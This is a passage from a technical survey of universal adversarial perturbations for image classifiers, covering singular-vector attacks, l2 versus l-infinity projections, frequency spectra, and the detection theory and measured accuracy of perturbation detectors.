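where e is about 2.718. A linear classifier with 1,000 classes has m = 999, so for δ = 0.2 the bound is about 260r. Figures in the original study of universal perturbations imply that r is roughly 50 for ImageNet, so a norm of 2,000 is only about 40r. For deep networks m is typically larger than the number of classes, which makes the bound weaker still. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that flat boundaries cannot fully explain such small universal perturbations, and that the curvature of the boundary matters. The contrast between weights and signs is therefore a useful guide to real universal perturbations but does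 not give their exact form.

### Universal perturbations as singular vectors

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, applied a linear approximation to a network's hidden layers instead of its final decision. Near an image x, a small perturbation v changes a layer's output by approximately J(x)v. The matrix J(x), called the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each output of the layer changes with each pixel value. If v disturbs an early layer strongly for many images, it will probably change many labels too. The attacker therefore solves

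$$\max_v \sum_x \|J(x)\,v\|_q^q \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|v\|_p=\xi$$

The solution is a (p, q)-singular vector of the matrix J made by stacking the Jacobians for all the images. Here p is the norm that limits the perturbation, and q is the norm the attacker uses to measure how much the layer's outputs change. The q-norm is the q-th root of the sum of the q-th powers of the absolute values, so a large q gives most weight to the outputs that change most. When p and q are both 2, the solution is the ordinary leading singular vector.

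To find the solution, Khrulkov and Oseledets used a generalised power method. It starts with some pattern v and repeatedly calculates

$$g = J^{\mathsf T}\psi_q(Jv), \qquad \psi_q(z)=\operatorname{sign}(z)\,|z|^{q-1}$$

where the function ψ applies to each entry separately. The pattern g plays the same role as the weights of a linear classifier. If p is 2, the next v is g rescaled to the limit. If p is infinity, it is ξ times the signs of g. For 64 images and one layer of VGG-19, the full matrix J would take up about 30 terabytes, so the program only ever computes its products with vectors, by automatic differentiation.

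In this account, the norm type determines the shape of the perturbation and the size of the limit determines only its strength. Doubling ξ doubles the solution without changing its direction. The well-known fast gradient sign method for per-image perturbations is a special case, with one image and the network's loss in place of a hidden layer. (The paper describes this case as p = 1, but its own formula gives signs only when p is infinity.)

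Khrulkov and Oseledets tested only l-infinity perturbations, with a limit of 10. With 64 images and q = 10, their best patterns had fooling ratios of 52% for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The VGG-19 pattern also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images, more than VGG-16's own pattern did. Larger values of q produced clearer edge-like textures, and the fooling ratio peaked at about q = 5.

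Disturbing a layer more strongly did not always raise the fooling ratio. In VGG-19, the layer with the best pattern had a singular value of 785, while another layer with a singular value of 3,064 had a fooling ratio of only 52%. The linear approximation evidently leaves out something important about how the later layers respond. The paper has no experiments with p = 2, so it does not test its mathematical prediction about the difference between norm types. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later extended the approach to perturbations that change only some pixels.

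The singular-vector method changes every value by exactly 10, except where g is zero, whereas the l-infinity perturbations in Akhtar and colleagues' experiments do not. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the resulting pattern has an l2 norm of 3,880 and 1.9 to 2.6 times the energy of the l-infinity perturbations they measured. Two attackers under the same l-infinity limit can therefore produce quite different patterns.

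### Rescaling and clipping

In the search algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the norm type matters only when the algorithm projects a pattern back within the limit. The two projections are

$$v \leftarrow \frac{\xi}{\|v\|_2}\,v \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_i \leftarrow \max\big(-\xi,\ \min(\xi,\ v_i)\big)$$

The l2 projection on the left rescales the pattern, and the l-infinity projection on the right clips each value separately.

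Clipping the pattern (12, −3, 25, 1) at 10 gives (10, −3, 10, 1), which has an l2 norm of 14.5. Rescaling the original to the same norm gives about (6.2, −1.6, 13.0, 0.5). Rescaling preserves the pattern's direction and proportions, so the third value is still 25 times the fourth. Clipping reduces that ratio to 10 and turns the pattern by about 20 degrees.

Each rescaling to the l2 limit shrinks the whole accumulated perturbation, so the contributions of early steps gradually fade. Clipping to the l-infinity limit changes only the pixels that exceed it. A pixel that repeated steps push in the same direction will therefore reach ±10 and stay there until a step pushes it back. This would produce patterns with many values at the limit and many below it, which is consistent with the measured norms of 2,400 and 2,850.

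### From pixels to frequencies

The detector's features come from a discrete cosine transform. In the transform's orthonormal form, the squared coefficients have the same sum as the squared pixel values, so an l2 limit on a grey pattern is the same l2 limit on its coefficients.

The largest value follows no such rule. Two perturbations of a 224 by 224 grey image can both have an l-infinity norm of 10 but very different largest coefficients. If every pixel changes by 10, all the energy goes into one coefficient, which equals 2,240. If only one pixel changes by 10, the energy spreads over many coefficients, none larger than 0.09.

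Clipping can also move energy between frequencies. The table shows the effect on a 2 by 2 image made from the four values in the previous example, with 12 and −3 in the top row and 25 and 1 in the bottom row.

| Coefficient | Original | Share of energy | Rescaled | Share of energy | Clipped | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness | 17.5 | 39% | 9.1 | 39% | 9 | 39% |
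| Left minus right | 19.5 | 49% | 10.1 | 49% | 11 | 58% |
| Top minus bottom | −8.5 | 9% | −4.4 | 9% | −2 | 2% |
| Checkerboard | −4.5 | 3% | −2.3 | 3% | 2 | 2% |

Rescaling lowers the logarithm of every absolute coefficient by 0.66, while clipping lowers the logarithms by between 0.57 and 1.45. Clipping therefore changes the distribution over frequencies that the detector could learn to recognise.

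Whether the energy will move to higher or lower frequencies is harder to predict in a full-sized image. If an attacker amplifies a smooth wave and clips it until it has only two values, about 81% of the energy remains at the original frequency, another 9% moves to three times that frequency, and the rest moves higher. This suggests that l-infinity patterns have sharper edges and more high-frequency energy. But a pixel grid cannot represent frequencies above a certain maximum, so if the wave is already fine-grained, some of the new energy folds back to lower frequencies.

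### What measured spectra show

No published work appears to have directly compared the spectra of l2 and l-infinity universal perturbations for the same network. The available measurements show, more generally, whether universal perturbations favour particular frequencies.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021) concluded that networks are highly sensitive to high frequencies. One experiment filtered out low frequencies during the search for a pattern against VGG-19. The resulting pattern was much harder to see but had a fooling ratio of 90.1%, compared with 94.4% without filtering. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that single Fourier waves, or repeating stripes of one frequency, could fool various networks at a high rate. It argued that at least some universal perturbations work through the same sensitivity.

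Results for per-image perturbations are more mixed. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) compared the cosine transforms of 200 small photographs before and after several attacks, and found that the attacks mostly changed middle and high frequencies. However, it divided each change by the photograph's own coefficient. Photographs usually have little high-frequency energy, so on this measure a perturbation spread evenly across frequencies would still look concentrated at high ones.

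*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) supports this more cautious reading. It found that perturbations for an ordinarily trained network are spread uniformly across frequencies, so they are biased toward high frequencies only relative to natural images. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) divided the spectrum more finely and found significant perturbations in the upper parts of the low-frequency bands.

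A perturbation's frequencies also depend on the dataset and the attack. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations were effective at both low and high frequencies on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, but mainly at low frequencies on Tiny ImageNet. Training a network to resist attacks also shifted the perturbations towards low frequencies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) makes its perturbations through an image generator and gets much smoother patterns than attacks that adjust pixels directly. An attacker can also choose the frequencies in advance. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes an attack that confines most of the perturbation to selected cosine patterns while keeping its norm within the limit.

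Because many other factors affect the spectrum, a detector that relies on frequencies might do well on an unfamiliar norm type and badly on an unfamiliar attack with a familiar norm type. The detector of Akhtar and colleagues also uses only what the rectifying network removes, so a difference between two perturbations can shrink or grow before it reaches the SVM.

### Telling the norm types apart

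A more direct way to look for a trace is to train a classifier to identify the type of perturbation. In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved for a simplified task that adversarial examples of different perturbation types follow different distributions and so can be distinguished. They supported this with experiments on several norm-limited attacks and on common image corruptions.

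The linear classifier from earlier shows why separation can be easy in a simplified setting. Suppose its weights follow a normal distribution, and compare the best pattern at an l2 limit of 2,000 with the best at an l-infinity limit of 10. The l2 distance D between the two patterns is about 2,580. If the clean images consisted of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around a known average, the best possible classifier would confuse the two types with probability

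$$\Phi\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Even with σ = 100, which is enormous on a scale from 0 to 255, the probability is below 10⁻³⁰, because small differences add up over 150,528 values. But this calculation assumes that the classifier knows both patterns exactly. A real detector has to recognise patterns it has never seen.

Maini and colleagues used their result to build PROTECTOR, which identifies the perturbation type and then passes the image to a classifier trained to resist that type. They proved that the attacker faces a tradeoff between fooling the type classifier and fooling the specialised classifier behind it. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, PROTECTOR outperformed earlier defences based on adversarial training by more than 5% when the attacker could choose among l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks, where the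 l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The 5% figure measures how well the whole system labels images, not how often it identifies the norm type correctly.

Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, measured identification accuracy for nine categories of perturbation that differed in algorithm and strength as well as norm type. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, a common type of image network, to name the category of each perturbed CIFAR-10 image. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It often confused an l-infinity version of DeepFool with projected gradient descent, another l-infinity attack with the same limit, but a classifier trained on just those two could separate them. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that attacks can produce recognisably different distributions even when the norm type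 and limit are the same.

These experiments used per-image perturbations, and different norm types often came from different algorithms. In Akhtar and colleagues' experiments, one search algorithm with two different projections produced all the real universal perturbations, including those in the test sets, so the two norm types may be harder to tell apart there. Even if they can be told apart reliably, a detector trained on one type won't necessarily fail on the other. It only has to separate perturbed images from clean ones, and two clearly different types of perturbation can lie on the same side of its decision boundary.

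## What detection theory predicts for an unfamiliar perturbation

Whether a detector catches an unfamiliar perturbation depends on how far the perturbation moves the detector's score. A rectifying network followed by an SVM is too complicated to analyze exactly, but statistical detection theory gives an exact answer for a simpler detector that compares each image with a template of the perturbation. Goel and Moulin built a detector of this kind for universal perturbations.

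### Choosing between two hypotheses

The detector has to choose between two hypotheses about an image x:

$$H_0:\ x \sim p_0 \qquad\qquad H_1:\ x \sim p_1$$

Clean images have probability density p₀, and perturbed images have density p₁. The defender sets a maximum false alarm rate, α, and wants the highest hit rate possible within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule is to flag an image when the likelihood ratio, p₁(x)/p₀(x), exceeds a threshold that gives a false alarm rate of α.

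A world with only four kinds of image shows why:

| Kind of image | Share of clean images | Share of perturbed images | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| B | 3% | 24% | 8 |
| C | 5% | 35% | 7 |
| D | 90% | 11% | 0.12 |

With α = 5%, the defender can flag A and B, which catches 54% of perturbed images. Flagging C instead would cause as many false alarms but catch only 35%, even though C is the most common kind among perturbed images.

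### The locally optimal detector

The defender needs p₁ to use this rule, and p₁ depends on the perturbations the attacker uses. Goel and Moulin considered an attacker who wants the target network to give every image the same label t. They chose this attack because earlier detectors had been tried only on perturbations with no chosen label. Those perturbations tend to push images towards a small number of labels, and it was unclear whether the detectors would work with more variety.

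Suppose the attacker picks a perturbation h at random from some distribution for the class t and adds εh to a clean image, where ε sets the strength. If the result is x, the clean image was x − εh. The density of perturbed images at x is therefore the average of p₀(x − εh) over all the perturbations the attacker might pick. When ε is small,

$$p_0(x-\varepsilon h) \approx p_0(x) - \varepsilon\, h\cdot\nabla p_0(x)$$

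Averaging replaces h with the mean perturbation for the class, written h̄ₜ. Dividing by p₀(x) and taking the logarithm then gives

$$\ln L_t(x) = -\varepsilon\,\bar h_t\cdot\nabla \ln p_0(x) + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

where L is the likelihood ratio. The result requires a smooth density p₀ and a distribution of perturbations in which very large ones are exponentially rare.

The gradient of ln p₀ points in the direction that makes the image more typical of clean images. If an attacker has added h, removing some of h should make the image more typical, so the gradient tends to point along −h. The detector measures how strongly it points that way.

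The defender does not know which label the attacker chose, so the detector calculates this correlation for every class and keeps the largest. The factor ε is the same for all classes and drops out, which leaves the score

$$T(x) = \max_t\big[-\bar h_t\cdot\nabla\ln p_0(x)\big]$$

The detector flags the image if T(x) exceeds a threshold τ. It is called "locally" optimal because the derivation holds for weak perturbations, which are also the hardest to detect.

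Taking the maximum over many classes makes the detector less sensitive. Suppose there are 1,000 classes whose correlations on clean images are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. A single correlation exceeds 1.645 on 5% of clean images, but the largest of 1,000 almost always does, so the threshold has to rise to about 3.9 to keep the false positive rate at 5%. If a perturbation raises the correlation for its own class by 3, the detector catches it about 23% of the time, compared with 91% if the defender had known the class. Real templates overlap, so the loss of sensitivity is probably smaller in practice.

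### Gaussian tiles

Nobody knows the density of natural images exactly, so Goel and Moulin replaced it with something manageable. They convert the image to grey, cut it into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels and treat the tiles as independent draws from one multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The gradient for tile i is then −Σ⁻¹(xᵢ − μ), and the score becomes

$$T(x) = \max_t \sum_i (\bar h_t)_i^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x_i-\mu)$$

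An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 784 tiles. The covariance matrix of a tile has 2,080 distinct entries, while that of the whole grey image would have about 1.26 billion. The 40,000 training images supply more than 31 million tiles, which is more than enough to estimate the tile covariance matrix.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives little weight to directions in which clean images vary a lot. It has the same effect as whitening, a change of coordinates after which clean images vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. TU Berlin's *Colored Gaussian Noise and Pre-Whitening* explains that correlation with the template, the standard method for uncorrelated noise, is optimal again after whitening.

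Perturbations with the same norm can have very different lengths after whitening. Suppose a tile has two neighbouring pixels, each with a standard deviation of 50, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The perturbations (10, 10) and (10, −10) have the same l2 and l-infinity norms, but their lengths after whitening are 0.21 and 0.89. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a difference between them stands out much more than a shared change in brightness.

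Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, found a similar contrast with a detector that measures how sharply pixel values change across an image. On one test photograph, two per-image attacks with an l-infinity limit of 16/255 raised this measurement to between 1.9 and 5.0 times its clean value. A smooth perturbation of the same amplitude changed it by less than 1%.

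### Two stages of training

Goel and Moulin first estimate μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and set the template h̄ₜ for each class to the average of the perturbations they computed for that class. They use 50 perturbations per class for CIFAR-10, 10 for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and two for ImageNet.

The second stage adjusts these values on a set of images, about half of which are perturbed. A logistic function turns T(x) − τ into a probability that the image is perturbed, and gradient descent lowers the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the true labels. The program stores the covariance as Σ = LLᵀ so that the updates can't produce a matrix with negative variances.

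After the second stage, Σ may not be the covariance of clean images, and the templates may not be averages of real perturbations. The detector is now a trained classifier that keeps the form of the optimal test, so its accuracy of about 95% to 99% for the networks in the study doesn't show that photographs follow the Gaussian model.

A longer version of the work, *Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), derives an approximate lower bound on the hit rate and reports that the bound is close to the measured rate. It also reports that its detector runs at least 100 times faster than the detector with a rectifying network.

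### When the template does not match the perturbation

Goel and Moulin used only l-infinity perturbations. The calculation below applies their theory to a case they did not study, and neither the result nor the numbers come from their paper.

Suppose the defender has one template, a, and the attacker adds a different perturbation, b. Clean images follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Dividing the score by its standard deviation on clean images gives

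$$T(x) = \frac{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}a}}$$

On clean images this score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Adding b to every image leaves the variance unchanged and moves the mean to

$$\frac{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}b}{\sqrt{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}a}} = s\,\rho$$

where

$$s=\sqrt{b^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}b}, \qquad \rho=\frac{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}b}{\sqrt{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}a}\,\sqrt{b^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}b}}$$

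The strength s is the length of the new perturbation after whitening, and ρ is the cosine of its angle with the template, also after whitening. The template's own length cancels out. With a threshold of z, the hit rate is

$$H = \Phi(s\rho - z)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a false alarm rate of 5%. In this Gaussian setting the formula is exact for a perturbation of any strength, because adding a fixed pattern only shifts the distribution.

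| Perturbation | Strength s | Cosine ρ | Mean shift | Hit rate | Accuracy, half the images perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 1 | 3 | 91% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar, equally strong | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 44% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar, 20% stronger | 3.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 56% | 76% |
| Perpendicular to the template | any | 0 | 0 | 5% | 50% |

A stronger perturbation can therefore be harder to detect than the familiar type. One that is 20% stronger is harder to detect if its cosine with the template is below 1/1.2, or about 0.83. At a cosine of 0.5, a perturbation would need twice the familiar strength to be equally easy to detect.

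This may help explain why Akhtar and colleagues' GoogLeNet detector, when trained on l2 perturbations, was less accurate on l-infinity perturbations, even though those perturbations had an l2 norm about 20% higher. But the last two columns do not predict that experiment's result, because a 20% higher pixel norm does not imply a 20% higher whitened strength.

A strength of 3 is realistic. If the threshold is halfway between the clean and perturbed means, accuracy is Φ(s/2), and the accuracies of Goel and Moulin's detector correspond to strengths between about 3.2 and 4.4. The same mismatch would hardly matter for much stronger perturbations. With a strength of 10 and a cosine of 0.5, the hit rate is above 99.9%. Two detectors can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy on equally unfamiliar perturbations if the perturbations differ in strength.

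The cosine between an l2 and an l-infinity perturbation is the same whichever one serves as the template. If each serves as the template for detecting the other, and both detectors have the same false alarm rate, the stronger perturbation must have the higher hit rate as long as the cosine is positive. Akhtar and colleagues report accuracy without separate hit and false alarm rates, so their results cannot test this prediction directly.

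### Similar pixels do not guarantee a good match

The cosine between two perturbations can change a great deal with whitening. The table uses the same two-pixel tile as before.

| First perturbation | Second perturbation | Cosine in pixels | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 8) | (8, 10) | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| (10, −2) | (2, −10) | 0.38 | 0.95 |

In the top row, the perturbations have similar effects on overall brightness but different effects on the small difference between the pixels. The reverse is true in the bottom row. Overall brightness varies so much between photographs that it is of little use to the detector. The cosine of 0.80 between the best l2 and l-infinity perturbations of a linear classifier is computed in pixel space, so it does not show how well a detector trained on one would catch the other. If clipping to the l-infinity limit mainly altered fine detail, the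 cosine after whitening could be considerably lower.

### Mismatched signals in radar

Radar engineers have a similar problem, because an echo can differ from the expected pattern across antennas and pulses when the antenna array has faults or the target manoeuvres. *Multichannel adaptive signal detection* (Liu, Liu et al., 2021) reviews research on this mismatch. For a classic radar detector from 1986, a key quantity is the squared cosine between the actual and expected signals after whitening. The cosine is squared because the echo's phase is unknown, so an inverted signal matches as well as an upright one. The image detector above uses a template with a known sign, so it flags perturbed images less often than clean ones if the perturbation has a negative cosine with the template.

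Liu and colleagues distinguish robust detectors, which tolerate a mismatch, from selective ones, which reject mismatched signals. A selective detector is useful when an enemy sends false signals from another direction, but a defender worried about an unfamiliar norm type would want a robust one. Engineers can make a detector more robust by replacing the single template with a subspace of possible signals. The extreme case is an energy detector, which ignores direction and tests only whether the whitened signal contains more energy than noise alone would.

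Ignoring direction makes weak perturbations very hard to detect. A 224 by 224 grey image has 50,176 values, and after whitening, the total energy of a clean image has a standard deviation of about 317 under the Gaussian model. A perturbation of strength 3 adds an average of 9. At a 5% false alarm rate, the energy detector would catch only 5.3% of such perturbations, and it would need a strength of about 31 to catch 91%. A useful detector for unfamiliar norm types therefore has to be based on some assumptions about what perturbations look like, but not on a single template.

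### Where the model stops applying

Real photographs are not Gaussian. Goel and Moulin's earlier paper, *Random Ensemble of Locally Optimum Detectors for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, compared a single normal distribution with mixtures of several as models of small image patches. The mixtures had a much higher hit rate when the perturbation was weak. Neighbouring tiles are also not independent. If they were, 784 tiles with a strength of 0.2 each would have a combined strength of 5.6, because the squares of the strengths add. The combined strength can be much lower if a detector with a single template sums over tiles whose random variation is positively correlated.

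Newer image models could replace the Gaussian. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, learn a denoiser D for each noise level σ. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the fact that such a denoiser also supplies the gradient of the log density of slightly noisy images:

$$\nabla\ln p_\sigma(x) = \frac{D(x)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

Substituting this into the locally optimal score gives a correlation between the template and x − D(x), the part of the input that the denoiser removes. Akhtar and colleagues' detector uses a residual of the same form, x − R(x), but they trained R to preserve the target network's labels rather than to remove random noise, so its residual need not follow the gradient of any density.

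R is also nonlinear, so adding a fixed perturbation to different images does not add a fixed pattern to their residuals. Taking logarithms of the DCT coefficients makes the shift vary even more. Adding 10 to a coefficient raises its logarithm by 2.40 if the coefficient of the clean residual is 1, but by only 0.10 if it is 100. The features therefore respond most at frequencies where the clean residual is weak, much as whitening gives more weight to directions in which clean images vary little, but no single strength or cosine holds for every image.

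A single template also poorly describes a detector trained on many perturbations. Suppose a defender has 20 perturbations, each of strength 3 and all perpendicular after whitening. A template equal to their average has a cosine of only 0.22 with each of them and catches about one in six perturbed images at a 5% false alarm rate. Giving each perturbation its own template and taking the largest score would catch about 60%. But neither detector would flag a new perturbation perpendicular to all 20 more often than it flags clean images.

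Real universal perturbations are nearly perpendicular in pixel space. Akhtar and colleagues kept the normalised dot product between perturbations of the same type to at most 0.15. If every pair had a whitened cosine of exactly 0.15, a template made by averaging 20 perturbations would have a cosine of 0.34 with a new one and detect about 27% of the images containing it. Their detector was more than 90% accurate on new perturbations of the familiar type, so it is unlikely to work by matching templates in this way. Its features suggest another possible explanation, because two residuals whose DCT coefficients have the same sizes but different signs can be perpendicular and still give the SVM identical features.

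The SVM also learns from a mixture of perturbations, and its boundary depends on the support vectors, not on an average perturbation. Applying the mismatch formula to this detector, even approximately, would require measuring how each norm type shifts the SVM's 50,176 features and how much those features vary between clean images. Akhtar and colleagues report neither measurement.

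## Detection accuracy when training and test norms match

When the norm type is the same in training and testing, published accuracies for detecting universal perturbations range from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to nearly 100%. Much of the difference comes from the detector's features and from the variety of the images and perturbations in the test. Because accuracy varies this much, a detector's result on an unfamiliar norm type means little unless it is compared with the same detector's result on the familiar one.

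### Principal components of faces

In *Are image-agnostic universal adversarial perturbations for face recognition difficult to detect?*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2018) gave an SVM either an image's raw pixel values or its coordinates along the principal components of a set of images. The first principal component is the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

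The tests used three face databases (MEDS, PaSC and Multi-PIE) and four networks (VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and CaffeNet). Some perturbations came from the search algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Others came from *Fast feature fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017), a method that doesn't need the target network's training images.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of perturbed images that the detector missed, the share of clean images it flagged, and the average of the two. When half the test images are perturbed, this average equals 100% minus the accuracy. The error rates were low, and the researchers concluded that detecting universal perturbations does not require a complex algorithm.

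Faces are a favourable case, though. With a linear SVM, adding a fixed pattern v shifts every image's score by the same amount, w · v. The detector works well if this shift is large compared with the spread of scores among clean images, and photographs of faces vary much less than photographs of arbitrary subjects.

### Three detectors on more varied images

Goel and Moulin retrained the principal-component detector, the rectifying-network detector and their own locally optimal detector on the same data. They used 500 perturbations in total for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, each designed to make the classifier output a chosen label. The l-infinity limit was 8 for the two CIFAR datasets and 10 for ImageNet. They perturbed half the test images.

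| Dataset | Target network | Locally optimal | Rectifying network | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 97.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-100 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 97.5% | 96.5% | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-164 | 94.7% | 94.9% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-100 | 95.2% | 95.3% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 98.6% | 96.6% | 61% |
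| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 50% |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 96.8% | 96.3% | 50% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 95.3% | 94.0% | 50% |

The locally optimal detector is more accurate in six rows, by up to two points. The rectifying-network detector is more accurate in the other three by at most 0.2 points, which is within sampling error for about 10,000 test images. Goel and Moulin also varied the strength of the perturbations, and on ImageNet their locally optimal detector caught weak ones better than the rectifying-network detector did.

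The paper describes separate training and test images but no separate test perturbations, so the detectors may have been trained on the same perturbations used to test them, applied to other photographs. Akhtar and colleagues, by contrast, tested theirs on perturbations kept out of training.

### Why principal components stop working

Goel and Moulin attribute the principal-component detector's failure to the diversity of the targeted perturbations. Perturbations aimed at many different labels have less in common than the untargeted ones in earlier tests.

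A linear SVM must detect all of them with a single direction w. If 500 equally strong patterns were perpendicular after whitening, the direction that treats them all equally would have a cosine of only 1/√500, or 0.045, with each. In the Gaussian model of the previous section, each pattern would then need a strength of about 21 for the detector to reach 68% accuracy, the best result in the last column. A detector aligned with the pattern would need a strength of slightly less than 1. Real patterns probably overlap more, but the calculation shows why a detector with a separate template for each label has such an advantage.

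On ImageNet, the choice of components makes detection even harder. Goel and Moulin kept 5,000 of the 50,176 components of a grey image, which account for more than 95% of the variation among images. Clean images vary most in these directions, so a small pattern is hardest to see in them. A pattern whose energy was spread evenly over all directions would have 10% of that energy in the retained components and 90% in the discarded ones, where clean images have less than 5% of their variation. Relative to the variation of clean images, the pattern would be at least 170 times as strong in the discarded components as in the retained ones.

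Discarding components cannot fully explain the low accuracy. On the CIFAR datasets, the researchers kept all 1,024 components because this gave the lowest error, and accuracy was still only 58% to 68%. A full set of components is a rotation of the pixels, so a linear SVM can draw the same boundaries with either.

### Features that record frequency and position

Each coefficient of the cosine transform is computed over the whole image, so it does not show where its frequency occurs. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* that a detector needs information about both frequency and location. For example, fine-grained variation is normal in grass but suspicious in a clear sky.

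Their detector replaces the cosines with weighted Krawtchouk polynomials, a family of wave-like functions that each concentrate on part of the image. Each function has an order n, which sets how many times it changes sign, and a parameter P between 0 and 1, which sets its position. On a line of pixels numbered from 0 to L, the function of order zero is

$$\bar K_0(z;P,L)=\sqrt{\binom{L}{z}P^z(1-P)^{L-z}}$$

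With L = 100 and P = 0.25, the function of order zero is a smooth bump centred on pixel 25, with about 95% of its energy between pixels 17 and 33. The function of order one changes sign once, at pixel 25. Higher-order functions oscillate more and spread over more of the line. Multiplying a horizontal function by a vertical one gives a two-dimensional pattern, and the inner product of that pattern with the image is a Krawtchouk coefficient.

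The coefficients are too numerous to use directly, so the detector groups them into frequency bands by √(n² + m²), where n and m are the orders in the two directions. For each position, it adds up the coefficients in each band and passes the sums to an SVM, the only part of the detector that is trained.

Each feature in this definition is a linear function of the pixels, because the sums keep the signs of the coefficients. With a linear SVM, the detector would therefore belong to the same family as the principal-component detector. The paper's main text does not name a kernel, so it is hard to tell how much of the detector's success comes from the features.

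### The overlap argument

Wang and colleagues describe detection in terms of two sets of coefficients. The set C_A contains the coefficients that hold most of the perturbation's energy, and C_D contains those to which the detector gives most weight. The detector's effectiveness depends on the intersection,

$$C_A \cap C_D$$

Suppose a linear detector gives a weight of 1 to coefficients 3 to 6 and a weight of 0 to the rest. The table shows how four perturbations with the same l2 norm change its score.

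| Coefficients changed | Values added | Overlap with the detector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 coefficients | 6 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 coefficient | 2 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 2, 2, 2 | none | 0 |
| 4, 5, 7 | 2, −2, 2 | 2 coefficients | 0 |

The last row shows that overlap is necessary for a linear detector but not sufficient, because changes with opposite signs can cancel.

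Wang and colleagues developed the argument for attackers who deliberately avoid the coefficients that a detector uses. It applies equally when a perturbation affects other coefficients by accident, such as when the attacker limited a different norm. A new norm type would then matter only as far as it changed the perturbation within C_D. The size of that change can't be predicted from the argument.

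### Results on faces and ImageNet

On MEDS and Multi-PIE, the Krawtchouk detector and a 2020 detector that combines a sine transform with wavelets were both about 100% accurate on universal perturbations. The 2020 detector came from the group behind the principal-component detector. None of the other five detectors in the comparison exceeded 90%. On ImageNet, the Krawtchouk detector was about five points more accurate than the 2020 detector and about ten points more accurate than the other five. No other detector exceeded 90% on ImageNet, so the Krawtchouk detector's accuracy was at most about 95%. Most of the figures for the other detectors came from the 2020 study, whose procedure Wang and colleagues followed.

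Accuracy varied more for per-image perturbations on ImageNet, from 81% to 99% across five target networks and three attacks. It was 91% for VGG-16 and the fast gradient sign method. Based on the paper's recall and precision figures, this detector caught 94% of perturbed images but also flagged about 12% of clean ones, which would be far too many where attacks are rare.

### Changing the images, the network or the attack

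Wang and colleagues also tested their detector on data that differed from its training data. In the first set of tests, they changed the image collection but still used universal perturbations as the attack. The false alarm rates below follow from the published recall and precision.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MEDS faces | 99.2% | 98.6% | 0.1% |
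| MEDS faces | ImageNet | 79.9% | 95.0% | 35% |
| PubFig faces | ImageNet | 77.2% | 98.9% | 45% |
| Multi-PIE faces | ImageNet | 58.8% | 99.9% | 82% |

The detectors trained on faces still detected nearly all the perturbed ImageNet photographs. Their accuracy fell because they also flagged many clean ones, apparently due to unfamiliar image content. Changing only the perturbation norm cannot raise the false alarm rate, so good results across image collections are not evidence of good results across norms.

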